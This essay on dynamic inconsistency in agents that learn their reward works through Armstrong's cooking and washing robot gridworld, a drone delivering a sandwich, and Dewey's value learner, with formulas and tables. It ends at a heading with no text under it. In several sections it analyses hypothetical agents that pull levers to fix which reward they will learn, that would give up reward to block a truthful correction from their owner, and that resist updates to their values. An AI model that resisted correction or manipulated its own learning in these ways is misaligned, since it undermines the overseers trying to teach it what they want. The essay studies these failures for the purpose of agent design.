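# Why an agent that learns its reward can want its future self to act differently

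## What it means for an agent to disagree with its future self

Dynamic inconsistency is a conflict between what an agent now wants its later self to do and what that later self will want to do. Economists first studied it in people who plan their spending and saving and then abandon the plan. It can also arise in an artificial agent whose designers have left it unsure of its goal. Such an agent must learn what to value while it acts, so it needs a rule for scoring plans before it has finished learning. With several rules that seem reasonable, an agent that follows the rule today would prefer not to follow it tomorrow.

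The standard illustration comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses must sail past the island of the Sirens, and he expects their song to take away any wish to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the story as a decision tree with two choice points. Before sailing, Ulysses can have his crew tie him to the mast, or he can sail free. If he is tied to the mast, he has no further choices, and the ship carries him home to Ithaca, somewhat humiliated. If he sails free, he must choose again once he hears the song, either to stay on the island for good or to continue home. Before he sails, he most prefers to go home without humiliation, then to go home with it, and last to stay with the Sirens. But he already knows that he will rank staying first once he hears them.

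### News and disagreement

Many abandoned plans involve no inconsistency. Suppose Ulysses sets out to sail straight home, then changes course when he learns from a passing crew that rocks block the strait. His earlier self would approve, because if asked beforehand what to do about rocks, he would have said to go round them. The two selves have different information, but they agree about what to do if the strait is blocked.

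Ulysses on shore disagrees with his future self about what to do if he hears the Sirens while untied. On shore, he plans to sail on in that case. Once he is at sea and hears the song, he chooses to stay, although he has learned nothing that he did not foresee. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* similarly describes a person who thinks they should do Y if things turn out a certain way, but does not do Y when things turn out that way. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) also considered a person whose expectations about his desires and means have all come true. He asked whether that person, if free to reconsider, would keep to his plan, and concluded that in general he would not.

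Disagreement is harder to identify in an agent that learns its reward, because its designers intend experience to change what it pursues. A change of aim halfway through is therefore not enough to show disagreement. The earlier self disagrees with the later one if, considering the same experience in advance, it would have wanted the later self to act differently.

An agent is dynamically consistent, or time-consistent, if for any later situation its earlier and later selves rank the available plans from that point on in the same way. A plan that covers every contingency and was best at the start then remains best as the agent carries it out. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would decline a chance to replace its own way of making decisions. This is a property of the agent's whole decision method, and it matters most for software, which may be able to rewrite itself. The two properties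 are connected because an agent that expects to disagree with its later self has a motive to rewrite that self if it can do so easily.

### The payment test

*Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, an essay on penalties meant to stop robots from causing side effects, defines an agent as time-inconsistent between two times if, at the earlier one, it would give up a positive amount of reward to limit its options at the later one. This definition gives a practical way to detect the conflict. Ulysses meets it because he accepts humiliation in order to remove a choice from his later self.

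The test works because a later self that ranks the options as the earlier self does will pick the option the earlier self would have picked. Removing other options cannot improve on that choice, so a consistent agent would give up no reward to remove them. An inconsistent agent will, and the essay's objection is that its environment can exploit this to extract reward from it for no benefit.

The test can mislead in two ways. First, someone who faces an opponent may gain by giving up some of their own options, because the opponent responds to the options that remain. They can do this without disagreeing with their future self, so the essay sets aside game theory with good reason. Second, an agent may refuse a restriction even though it expects to disagree with its future self, because, as Strotz observed, people who do not know their future tastes and opportunities will also pay to keep options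 open.

In the essay's own, stranger example, a robot wants to reach a blue button and incurs a penalty whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. It has no interest in the red button, yet it would accept a one-time penalty to block one of its own moves for a while, because it could then walk directly to the blue button without further penalties. In the essay, this counts as inconsistency. It is less clear that it counts under the definition by rankings, since the robot is blocking a move that its later self would never have made. Accepting a penalty to restrict a later self is therefore good evidence of disagreement only when the restriction changes what the later self does.

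### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

Agents with the same conflict of preferences can behave quite differently, depending on what they foresee and what they can bind themselves to do.

A naive agent follows whatever plan looks best now and wrongly expects its later selves to carry it out. For example, a naive Ulysses sails without being tied to the mast, intending to listen to the Sirens and then go home, but he stays on their island for good.

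A sophisticated agent predicts what its later selves will choose and picks the best plan that they will carry out. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts that he would not go home if he sailed past the Sirens untied, so he rules out that plan and chooses the best remaining one, which is to have his crew tie him to the mast.

A committed agent binds itself at the start to the plan it then evaluates as best. A committed Ulysses would sail without being tied to the mast, hear the Sirens' song and go home, because nothing he came to want at sea could change what he did.

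In the sense used here, the Ulysses of the poem is a sophisticated agent rather than a committed one, even though he is bound by a rope, because he finds a mast among his options and settles for his second-best outcome. Strotz drew the line differently. He used "precommitment" for any step by which a person binds his future conduct, whether irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for misbehaviour, and "consistent planning" for the approach of a person who cannot bind himself and so chooses the best plan that he will actually follow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, a penalty gives the later self a reason to cooperate, while a rope removes its power to do anything else.

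Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe time inconsistency as an artifact of bad planning, in which the agent incorrectly anticipates its own actions. This description fits the naive agent well but the sophisticated agent badly, because the sophisticated agent anticipates its actions correctly and would still like its later self to act otherwise. Foresight keeps it from making a plan it won't follow, but its present and future rankings still differ.

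### From consumers to learning agents

The problem entered economics through Strotz, who opened his paper with Ulysses' orders to his crew and traced the conflict to the way people weight pleasures by how far they are from the present. Earlier writers had noticed people paying to forestall their own impulses, but the psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, credits Strotz as the first theorist to explain the need for commitment by a basic inconsistency over time. Uncertainty about goals entered the design of artificial agents much later. Daniel Dewey, in *Learning What to Value* (2011), objected that agents built to maximise expected reward have a goal that does not match human goals. LessWrong's *Value learning* credits him with the alternative of giving the agent probabilities over many possible utility functions instead of a single one. As *Value learners & wireheading*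 explains his rule, the agent weights each possible future by the beliefs about utility it would hold in that future. In April 2018 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined alternatives to this weighting. He showed that some small changes to the value function produce an agent that disagrees with its later self, and that another produces an agent that is consistent but very strange.

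### The learning agent in symbols

At each step, the agent takes an action and receives an observation. A history h_n is the sequence of actions and observations over the first n steps. The agent stops after m steps, where m is fixed in advance, and h_m is called a complete history. For any i up to m, h_i is the first i steps of h_m. Everitt and colleagues make the same simplification, with an agent that cares about everything up to step m and nothing after it.

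A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every history. It therefore already includes the agent's response to any news it might receive, so the agent can change course and still be following its policy.

A reward function R assigns a number to each history. The total reward of a complete history under R is R(h_1) + R(h_2) + … + R(h_m), where h_i is the history after step i. An agent that knew its reward function would need only that function and a model of its environment to choose its actions. A learning agent has several candidate reward functions and a learning process ρ, which turns a history into probabilities over the candidates. The probability that R is the right reward function, given the history h, is written ρ(R | h).

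Some versions of the theory let ρ depend on the policy as well as the history, but the basic cases do not need this. More importantly, the definition of a learning process does not require the probabilities to reflect any fact outside the agent's control. A learning process can use a list that nobody can alter or one that the agent can rewrite.

A value function is the score that the agent gives, at a history, to each policy it could follow from there. Suppose the agent might later reach a history h_n, and two policies differ only at h_n and at the histories that continue it. The agent is dynamically consistent if it ranks the two policies now as it will rank them at h_n, for every such pair of policies and every such h_n.

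### One template for four value functions

The value functions that matter here all fit a single template:

V(h_n, π) = sum over h_m of P(h_m | h_n, π) × [ sum over R of ρ(R | X) × ( sum from i = s to m of R(h_i) ) ]

The innermost sum in the formula adds up the rewards from step s onward that one candidate reward function R gives along one complete history. The middle sum averages these totals over the candidates, weighting each by its probability given some history X. The outer sum averages the results over all the complete histories that might follow, weighting each by P, its probability given the history so far and the policy.

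This leaves X and the starting step s to be specified. X determines whether the score uses the agent's current beliefs about the reward, the beliefs it will have at the end, or the beliefs it has at each moment along the way. The starting step s determines whether the score includes reward from steps already taken.

| Value function | X, the history that sets the weights | s, the first step counted |
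|---|---|---|
| Full-history, V | h_m, the complete history | 1 |
| Future-regarding, V_f | h_m, the complete history | n + 1 |
| Change-averse, V_a | h_n, the history so far | 1 |
| Volatile, V_v | h_i, the history up to the step in question | 1 |

For V_v the weights change from step to step, so ρ moves inside the innermost sum and multiplies each reward separately.

A small calculation shows how far the scores can differ. Suppose an agent with a lifetime of three steps has two candidate reward functions, A and B. It has taken one step, so n = 1, and the policy under consideration leads with certainty to the following complete history.

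| Step | Reward under A | Reward under B | Probability of A after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

By the end the agent is certain of A. The full-history value function therefore scores all three steps by A, which gives 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8. The future-regarding one also uses A but leaves out the step already taken, which gives 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. The change-averse one uses the agent's current even odds, so it averages A's total of 0.8 and B's total of 0.4 to get 0.6. The volatile one scores each step by the agent's belief at that step, which gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7.

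A difference between two such scores does not matter in itself, because an agent uses its value function only to compare policies. If the agent knew from the outset that A was right, V_f would be 0.2 here and the other three value functions would be 0.8, but all four would rank every pair of policies the same way. The weights would be the same whichever history filled the blank X, and every policy still available to the agent would include the 0.6 from the first step. Strotz included past consumption in his formula for a similar reason, since it is already fixed and cannot affect the choice. A learning agent's past is also fixed, but later steps can still change its score by changing which reward function applies to it.

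## An agent that counts only the reward still to come

The future-regarding value function, V_f, leaves out the reward from steps an agent has already taken. This causes problems even though the agent can't change what it has already done. Armstrong showed this with a household robot whose owner has not yet said whether its job is to cook or to wash.

### The robot and its grid

The robot lives on a grid of six squares and starts on the centre one. The square to the north is a room with two uncooked pizzas, and the square to the south is a room with a splatter of mud. A lever marked Wash is one step west of the centre, and a lever marked Cook is two steps east, past an empty square. The robot acts by entering a square. Entering the north room cooks both pizzas, entering the south room cleans up the mud, and entering a lever's square pulls the lever. All the other edges are walls, and walking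 into one switches the robot off and ends the episode.

There are two candidate reward functions. The cooking reward gives 1/2 for each pizza, so 1 for both, and nothing for the mud. The washing reward gives 1/2 for the mud and nothing for the pizzas. Both rewards subtract 1/20 for every step that leaves the robot running, so they subtract nothing for the last step, into a wall.

The robot starts out believing that the washing reward and the cooking reward are equally likely to be the correct one. Entering the Wash square makes it certain that the washing reward is correct, and entering the Cook square makes it certain that the cooking reward is. If it visits both levers, the last one determines its belief. A lever the robot can push itself is a poor source of information about what its owner wants, but it keeps the calculations short. The robot's lifetime is twenty steps, so it never runs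 out of time in the examples that follow.

### The plan that is best at the start

Before the first step, there is no past reward to leave out, so each plan has the same value under V_f as under the full-history value function V. Both use the reward function the robot will believe in at the end.

If the robot goes north and then switches itself off, it stays at even odds, gets half credit for the pizzas and earns 1/2 − 1/20 = 0.45. Doing both jobs without touching a lever earns (1 + 1/2)/2 − 3/20 = 0.6. Pulling the Cook lever and then coming back for the pizzas takes five steps and earns 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. In the best plan (N, S, E, E, E), the robot cooks the pizzas, returns to the centre, walks east to pull the Cook lever and switches itself off against the wall there. That takes four penalised steps and earns 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, a little more than the previous plan because the robot doesn't have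 to walk back.

Only the first of these actions earns any reward. The three penalized actions that follow subtract 0.15 in total and raise the credit for the pizzas from one half to 1. In his follow-up essay *Reward function learning*, Armstrong (2018) remarks that these later actions only "justify" the reward from the first one.

### What changes once the pizzas are cooked

After the moves N, S, the robot is back on the centre square. The pizzas are done, the mud is still there, and the odds are still even. The table gives four ways to continue, assuming the robot follows each one to the end. The total is the score for the whole episode under the reward function the robot believes is correct at the end.

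| Continuation after N, S | Score under V_f | Past reward that V_f leaves out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, E, E (pull Cook, stop) | −0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| S, S (wash, stop) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| W, E, S, S (pull Wash, wash, stop) | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| S, N, W, W (wash, pull Wash, stop) | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.25 |

V_f ranks these continuations in the reverse order of their totals. Going to the Cook lever now looks like two wasted steps, because it would only raise the score of pizzas that V_f no longer counts. Pulling the Wash lever looks attractive, because V_f counts the full credit it gives for the mud but not the drop it causes in the pizzas' score.

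The omitted part can be written out with the template from the previous section:

V(h_n, π) − V_f(h_n, π) = sum over R of E[ρ(R | h_m) | h_n, π] × (R(h_1) + … + R(h_n))

The last bracket is the reward that R gives for the steps already taken, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front, E[ρ(R | h_m) | h_n, π], is the probability that the agent expects to assign to R at the end if it follows π from here, and it can depend on π. After N, S the bracket is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9 for the cooking reward and −2/20 = −0.1 for the washing reward. If the robot expects to end up assigning probability q to the cooking reward, the omitted term is 0.9q − 0.1(1 − q) = q − 0.1. One lever makes q equal 1 and the other makes it 0, so the choice of lever changes the omitted term by 1, which is twice the most the mud could be worth.

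The term is zero at the start and becomes important as soon as the robot cooks, so the disagreement begins after the first step. From the north room, going for the mud already has the highest V_f, at 0.3. Nobody watching would notice the disagreement yet, because the next step in both that plan and the original one is south.

A larger past success does not restrain the later self either. If the pizzas were worth 100 instead of 1, the robot on the centre square would still compare −0.10 with 0.35 and go for the mud. V_f is harmless when the agent's policy cannot shift the expected final probabilities, because the omitted term is then the same for every continuation. The levers violate that condition about as strongly as a learning process can.

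### The naive robot

The naive robot sets off north, planning to go to the Cook lever afterwards. Once it has cooked the pizzas, it prefers the mud, so it steps south to get it. On the centre square, two plans tie at 0.35, and what happens next depends on how the robot breaks the tie.

Suppose the robot chooses S, N, W, W, which means washing first and pulling the Wash lever afterwards. It steps south and cleans up the mud. Cleaning the mud is now in the past as well, so a trip to the Wash lever would take two steps and bring no reward that V_f still counts. The robot walks into the nearest wall instead. It has abandoned two plans in four moves, for the same reason each time. It never touched a lever, so it finishes at even odds and earns (1 + 1/2)/2 − 3/20 = 0.6.

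If it breaks the tie the other way, it pulls the Wash lever, returns to the centre, washes and stops. This time it does what it planned, because the mud stays ahead of it until the last step that carries a penalty. It ends up certain that its reward is the washing one, which gives nothing for the pizzas. Its total is 1/2 − 5/20 = 0.25.

So the robot does better by breaking its second plan than by keeping it. The second plan would have given the robot no credit for the pizzas, in whichever order the robot carried it out, but a robot that loses interest halfway keeps half the credit.

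### The sophisticated robot

A sophisticated robot using V_f finds the best plan that its later selves will carry out by backward induction, working backwards from situations in which little remains to be done. The robot's grid is small enough to solve this way by hand. More generally, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show in *Time Consistent Discounting* that a rational policy exists for an agent that knows its discounting of future reward is time-inconsistent.

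If both jobs are done, there is no more reward to be had, and the robot walks into the nearest wall.

Suppose the robot has just cooked the pizzas and the mud remains. Stopping in the north room is worth 0 under V_f. Going to the Wash lever and then to the mud takes four steps that each subtract 1/20, so it is worth 1/2 − 4/20 = 0.3. Washing without the lever is worth at most 0.15, and the robot can't count on washing first and pulling the lever later, since it would stop as soon as the floor was clean. So it goes to the Wash lever. It does so even if it was certain of the cooking reward a moment earlier, because the Wash lever overrides the Cook lever. Any plan that cooks while the mud remains therefore ends with the washing reward and no credit for the pizzas.

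This rules out both the original plan and the one that looked like a safe second best, which was to go to the Cook lever first and then cook (E, E, W, W, N, N) for 0.75. After reaching the north room, the robot would go on to the Wash lever and the mud, and finish with 1/2 − 9/20 = 0.05.

Now suppose the mud is gone and the pizzas remain, with the robot in the south room at even odds. The plan with the highest value is to cook and then visit the Cook lever, which takes five charged steps and is worth 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. But the robot would stop after cooking, so cooking first is worth only 1/2 − 2/20 = 0.4. Visiting the lever before cooking takes six charged steps and is worth 1 − 6/20 = 0.7. Every later self will follow this plan, because the pizzas are still to come and the lever raises what they will earn.

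At the start, a first step north gives 0.25 and one west gives 0.55. A first step south carries a penalty of 1/20, earns nothing under the cooking reward and leads to the 0.7 just found, for a total of 0.65. The full plan is therefore S, N, E, E, W, W, N, N, in which the agent washes the mud, pulls the Cook lever, cooks and stops. Armstrong gives this plan and explains the first step as a way to ensure that the future self has no interest in the washing reward.

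The plan E, E, W, W, S, N, N, N earns the same total. The robot pulls the Cook lever first, then washes, then cooks, which again takes seven charged steps and earns 1 − 7/20 = 0.65. The robot might abandon this plan when it returns from the lever to the centre square, certain of the cooking reward and one step from the pizzas. Going straight north and stopping there would earn 0.95, but the robot foresees that it would not stop, and that the detour to the Wash lever would leave it with 0.25 from that point on. Washing first and then cooking gives 1 − 3/20 = 0.85, so it turns south. Once the mud is gone, it has no reason to depart from the remaining steps, so it can carry out this plan and the two plans do tie.

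In both plans, the mud and the lever come before the pizzas, because once the robot has cooked, it will neglect the Cook lever and misuse any mud that is left. Visiting the lever first takes one extra step, which loses the robot 0.05. Removing the mud takes a two-step detour south, which loses it another 0.10. Together these losses account for the whole gap between 0.8 and 0.65.

The second loss meets the payment test from the previous section, because the robot gives up reward to remove an option that a later self would have used. It has no way to restrain that later self directly, so it cleans the floor instead. An owner might well conclude that the robot cares about both jobs, even though the washing adds nothing to its final score.

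### What each robot ends up with

| Robot | Actions | Reward function believed at the end | Reward for jobs | Charged steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | N, S, E, E, E | Cooking | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Sophisticated, mud first | S, N, E, E, W, W, N, N | Cooking | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Sophisticated, lever first | E, E, W, W, S, N, N, N | Cooking | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Naive, mud first | N, S, S, S | Even odds | 0.75 | 3 | 0.60 |
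| Naive, lever first | N, S, W, E, S, S | Washing | 0.5 | 5 | 0.25 |

All the totals count every step and use the reward function believed at the end. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses the same standard, defining the value of a policy as the expected reward under the reward function ultimately learnt. The robot also uses this standard at the start, when V_f and V agree, so the naive robot does badly by its own initial measure.

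With everything else unchanged, the robot abandons the Cook lever for the mud at any charge below 1/8 per step, not just at 1/20. Between 1/8 and 1/6, the mud is no longer worth the walk, but the robot still doesn't go to the Cook lever and instead switches itself off in the north room. It carries out its original plan only when the charge is above 1/6, because the best plan is then to cook and stop.

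### Should the past matter at all?

One could defend V_f by saying that the robot is right to forget the pizzas. Economics textbooks warn against letting sunk costs, which can't be recovered, influence a decision. In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, the philosopher Kauppinen (2020) calls the general form of this advice the Principle of Future Exclusivity, under which past events matter to a choice only so far as they affect what happens next. By that principle, the robot on the centre square can gain from the mud but not from the Cook lever.

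Kauppinen rejects the principle, though he accepts the usual examples behind it. In one example, someone has paid $120 for a concert ticket that nobody else wants, then receives a free ticket for a band they much prefer on the same night. He agrees that going to the first concert to avoid wasting the money would be irrational, since the money is gone either way. But he draws a narrower rule from the case. A past investment is sunk if and only if nothing the person can do, now or later, would make a noteworthy difference to its value for them.

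The penalties for steps the robot has already taken are sunk, because they are 1/20 each under both reward functions and neither lever can change them. But the pizzas in its past will still count for 1, 1/2 or 0, depending on where the robot goes next. V_f ignores both, although only the penalties are safe to ignore.

None of this requires the robot to act backwards in time. Kauppinen borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto, in which even a chronicler who knew everything that was happening in 1618 could not have known that the Thirty Years War had begun. Whether those events began a thirty-year war depended on what came later, although nothing later caused them. The Cook lever likewise changes what cooking the pizzas was worth without changing the pizzas themselves.

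The human cases are more open to dispute. Kauppinen imagines Jerry, a lawyer and former addict, who must choose between two equally worthy charities where he would be equally happy and successful. Kauppinen argues that Jerry has a reason to prefer the one that works with young people struggling with addiction, because the work would put his own bad years to use, and that he would still have this reason even if a pill made him forget those years. A skeptical reader could reply that the work would only make Jerry feel better about his past, without making that past any better. Answering this objection requires a theory of what makes a life go well, which Kauppinen supplies. The robot case requires no such theory, because the designers have stipulated that the reward function the robot believes in at the end scores every step, so later steps can change what earlier ones are worth.

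One might still object that pulling a lever is too easy a way to improve the past. Liu (2024), in *Prudential Redemption and Its Significance*, argues that a later success can reduce the weight of an earlier failure or sacrifice in a person's life, but only if something suitable connects the two, such as a lesson learnt from the failure. In Liu's example, a songwriter named Ayumi leaves home to pursue a career in music, never makes a name for herself, and meets a good partner through her part-time job in a coffee shop. The move led to the relationship, but Liu denies that the relationship redeems what Ayumi gave up for music. By a standard like this, the trip to the Cook lever does not redeem the pizzas. This is a fair objection to letting a lever determine what the robot should value, but it doesn't support V_f, because the robot that ignores its past is just as ready to pull a lever and,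 in the worst run, pulls the wrong one.

The advice to look only forward is sound for agents whose score is a plain sum, with each term settled at its own step. Dropping the past terms then lowers every option by the same amount. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) treats such sums as a special case. In general, a value function assigns a number to a whole history, and it is restrictive to assume that this number can be built up stage by stage. The robot's score is not such a sum, because what it earned at step one depends on which lever it has visited by step four. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues avoid the issue by defining a reward function only on complete histories, so the agent has no separate past rewards to drop.

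Future Exclusivity would not resolve the disagreement between the robot's earlier and later selves in any case. At the start, all the reward is still to come, so the first self counts only future reward when it plans the trip to the Cook lever. The later self also counts only future reward when it refuses to go. Both follow the principle, but they still disagree about what the robot should do on the centre square.

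## An agent that judges the future by its present guess at the reward

The change-averse value function, V_a, counts past reward, so it avoids the mistake that sent the robot after the mud. Its fault is that it scores every possible future using the probabilities the agent gives to the candidate reward functions today, even futures in which the agent will have learned more.

### The drone that would rather not know

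In *Value learners & wireheading*, a drone has to bring its owner a sandwich but doesn't know whether the owner is at home or at work. It gives equal weight to two utility functions (rules that each score a whole history at once), one favouring going home and the other favouring going to the workplace. For a small penalty, it could find out where the owner is, adopt the right utility function and deliver the sandwich properly. But if the drone evaluates this plan by its present weights, it sees no benefit, because those weights rate both destinations equally.

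The post gives no numbers, but when the two deliveries differ in value, the drone does worse than just miss a benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that delivering to the home is worth 1 if the owner is there, delivering to the office is worth 0.6 if the owner is there, and delivering to the wrong place is worth nothing. If the owner is equally likely to be in either place, flying home has an expected value of 0.5 and flying to the office has an expected value of 0.3, so the drone plans to fly home.

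Now suppose the owner is about to text the drone their location, which takes nothing away from the drone's reward, and the drone knows that its later self will go wherever the owner names. Half the time it will go home, which scores 0.5 by its present guess, and half the time it will go to the office, which scores 0.3, for an average of 0.4. The drone would therefore give up as much as 0.1 in reward to block the text. Yet by obeying the text, it would earn 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half, or 0.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for flying home without it.

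When the drone imagines the owner texting "office", it imagines flying to the office but still gives only even odds that the owner is there. This is strange, because the drone has no doubt that the text would be true. The odds stay even because V_a takes its weights from the history so far, which doesn't yet include the text.

The drone is inconsistent by both tests from the opening section. If the owner texts "office", the earlier drone wants the later one to fly home anyway, by 0.5 to 0.3, while the later drone wants to fly to the office, by 0.6 to 0. The earlier drone would also give up some reward to stop the later one from acting on what it learns.

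### Why every message looks like noise

Suppose the text is less reliable, and the owner names the right place with probability q. If q is above 5/8, the later drone goes wherever the owner names, and the true expected reward is 0.8q. If q is below 5/8, it flies home whatever the text says, because a home delivery is worth more and the text is too unreliable to outweigh that. A more reliable text is therefore worth more to the owner, but V_a scores the obedient plan at 0.4 for every q.

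That score would be correct if a prankster chose "home" or "office" by tossing a coin and fooled the later drone into obeying. Under V_a, all news about the reward counts as noise that the later self will mistakenly follow.

News about the reward can therefore never have positive value under V_a, as long as it doesn't change the available actions or their results. Whatever the drone hears, the action it then takes can't have a higher present score than the action it now ranks best, so the average over everything it might hear can't be higher either. At best, the news does no harm, which happens when the drone still takes that action or another it now considers equally good.

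V_a does give full value to news about the rest of the world, such as a report that a storm has closed the route home, because the formula already accounts for how such a report would change the outcome of each flight. So the trouble depends partly on how the designer describes the problem. The owner's location is an ordinary fact, and the post calls value learning unnecessarily indirect for this case. With a single utility function that rewards putting the sandwich in the owner's hands, wherever the owner is, the drone would value the text.

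Foresight lowers this agent's reward. The naive drone does best here, although the naive robot came last with V_f. The drone expects to fly home whatever the owner texts, so it sees no reason to block the text. It then reads the text, changes its mind and earns 0.8 on average. The committed drone binds itself to fly home and earns 0.5. The sophisticated drone predicts that it would obey the text, gives up some reward to block it, and ends up with 0.5 minus that amount. But the naive drone learns only what it can without giving up reward. It wouldn't give up any to ask the owner, since it expects to ignore the answer.

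### Levers in the rooms

Armstrong illustrated the same value function with a variant of the robot's grid. He moved the Cook lever into the north room, where the pizzas are, and the Wash lever into the south room, where the mud is. Entering a room now does the job there and makes the robot certain that it should value that job. The rewards and the penalty of 1/20 per step are unchanged.

At the start, the robot gives each reward function probability 1/2, and V_a uses those odds for the whole episode. The best plan is to do both jobs and stop (N, S, S, S), which scores 0.6, as it did at even odds on the original grid. Doing the jobs in the other order (S, N, N, N) scores the same. But if the robot goes north first, it becomes certain of the cooking reward, and the mud loses all its value.

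| Continuation from the north room | Total by the first self's even odds | Total by the later self's certainty of cooking |
|---|---|---|
| N (stop) | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| S, S, S (wash, then stop) | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The later robot walks into the wall. Its first self scores that outcome at 0.45, and its last self scores it at 0.95.

A sophisticated robot behaves the same way, because it cannot do a job without entering the room. It knows that it will stop after its first job. Going south first would leave it with 1/4 − 1/20 = 0.2 by its present odds, so it goes north for 0.45. It would sacrifice up to 0.15 in reward to have someone disconnect the levers beforehand.

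Leaving past reward out of V_a would change nothing, because past reward can't affect the ranking once the weights are fixed.

Armstrong points out that the later robot is more satisfied than the earlier one, which was not so with V_f. But entering the north room makes the robot certain that its job is cooking, regardless of what the owner wants. Suppose the owner is equally likely to want either job, and the levers have no connection with which one. In that case, stopping after the pizzas earns 0.45 on average and doing both jobs earns 0.6, so the earlier robot is right to object. The drone's first self is wrong to object, because the owner's text tracks where the owner is, but an agent using V_a resists a true report as much as a meaningless lever.

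Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, had already warned that an agent tends to resist further updates to its present values, and that the problem is more acute when the agent learns "on the job". A drone that is still learning while it makes deliveries can act on its present guess at the reward to interfere with its next lesson, whereas a drone that gets all its lessons before its first flight has little chance to do so.

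### Dewey's value learner

The rule that Dewey proposed in *Learning What to Value* changes which beliefs do the weighting. In the notation used here, his agent scores a policy as follows:

score(h_n, π) = sum over h_m of P(h_m | h_n, π) × [ sum over U of ρ(U | h_m) × U(h_m) ]

Each U is a candidate utility function, weighted by the probability ρ(U | h_m) that the agent would assign to it at the end of the complete history. If each U adds up the rewards from one reward function, Dewey's formula is the full-history value function V. V_a differs only in using ρ(U | h_n) instead of ρ(U | h_m).

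For the drone, that difference affects only one of the four plans worth considering.

| Plan | Score under V_a | Score under Dewey's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Block the text, fly home | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Block the text, fly to the office | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Read the text, fly home regardless | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Read the text, fly where the owner names | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The scores don't include anything a drone gives up to block the text. A drone that used Dewey's rule would give up as much as 0.3 in score to receive the text, while the other drone would give up as much as 0.1 to block it.

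Dewey's rule also removes the disagreement. The bracket in the formula depends only on the complete history, so each complete history has one fixed score, which the agent uses at every step. As *Value learners & wireheading* puts it, an attempt to change utility functions on the basis of the history "just gives you back a utility function."

The gap between the two scores has two parts. Write T_R for the total reward that R gives along the complete history, and E for the average over the histories that the agent expects under the policy. Then:

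V − V_a = sum over R of Cov(ρ(R | h_m), T_R) + sum over R of (E[ρ(R | h_m)] − ρ(R | h_n)) × E[T_R]

Cov is the covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when the agent tends to earn more under R in the futures where it comes to believe in R. If the drone obeys the text, the covariance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the home function and 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 for the office function. These add up to 0.4, which is the whole gap between 0.4 and 0.8. The second sum is zero because the drone expects its final probability for each function to average 0.5.

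In the grid, by contrast, nothing is random, so the covariance is zero. The gap between 0.45 and 0.95 comes entirely from the second sum, because going north raises the probability of cooking from 1/2 to 1. Dewey's rule counts both sums, which V_a ignores. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey remarked that if the probabilities over utility functions are well behaved, the agent can't deliberately raise the probability of one of them, which would keep the second sum at zero. The levers let the robot do exactly that, so a full-history learner has a motive to manipulate what it learns.

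### The value of information about values

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good showed that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility, a result that favours reading the text. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions under which the result holds, including dynamic consistency. The V_a drone is not dynamically consistent, so it can expect a loss from free evidence without contradicting Good's result.

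Good's theorem assumes that the agent's values are settled. London and Mohseni prove a counterpart for an agent that is still working out its values. Their agent splits an option it has treated as one thing, such as dividing an orange with someone, into versions, such as keeping the seeds or keeping the rind. Before this refinement, it values the option at the average of the values it expects to give the versions. Afterwards, it can choose the best version. If the versions might differ in value, the expected value of the best one is higher than the average, so the refinement has strictly positive expected value. When each refinement also brings some loss of value and the gains shrink towards zero, the agent should continue until the next expected gain is smaller than the loss.

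The theorem depends on what London and Mohseni call a reflection principle, which says that the agent's present valuation of an option must equal the valuation it expects to reach after more thought. A drone that uses V_a satisfies this principle for each destination. It values flying home at 0.5 now and expects to value it at 1 or 0, with equal chances, after the text. It values flying to the office at 0.3 now and expects to value it at 0.6 or 0, again with equal chances. The drone differs from the agent in the theorem in how it scores its later choice. London and Mohseni, like Dewey, measure the gain by the agent's refined values, whereas V_a keeps using the old ones. A drone that used V_a would therefore have no reason to act on their proof, but the proof gives the drone's designer a good reason not to use V_a.

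### Why designers plan with the current guess

V_a is tempting because it is simple. The designer averages the candidate reward functions, weighted by their present probabilities, and gives the resulting reward function to an ordinary planner. When new evidence comes in, the program updates the probabilities and plans again. It never has to predict what it will believe later, whereas Dewey's agent has to do so for every complete history it considers. *Value learners & wireheading* ends by calling such learners "computationally unrealistic".

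The same post sketches a smaller example, an AI that must flag every 9 in a set of images of handwritten digits. After each image, its designers retrain a neural network on all the examples so far, and the network scores flagging and not flagging. The simplest agent takes whichever choice scores higher at that moment. It does no planning, so its performance depends entirely on the quality of the network. Practice rounds that didn't count would improve the network, but this agent wouldn't want to play them, unlike an agent that scored its actions by the network it expected to have later.

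The agent's designers might never notice this weakness. In this example, humans supply corrections without being asked, and an agent that replans with its latest estimate of the reward uses them well, as the naive drone does. The weakness appears only when the agent has to decide whether to seek a correction, or becomes able to predict and prevent one.

### Assistants that can ask

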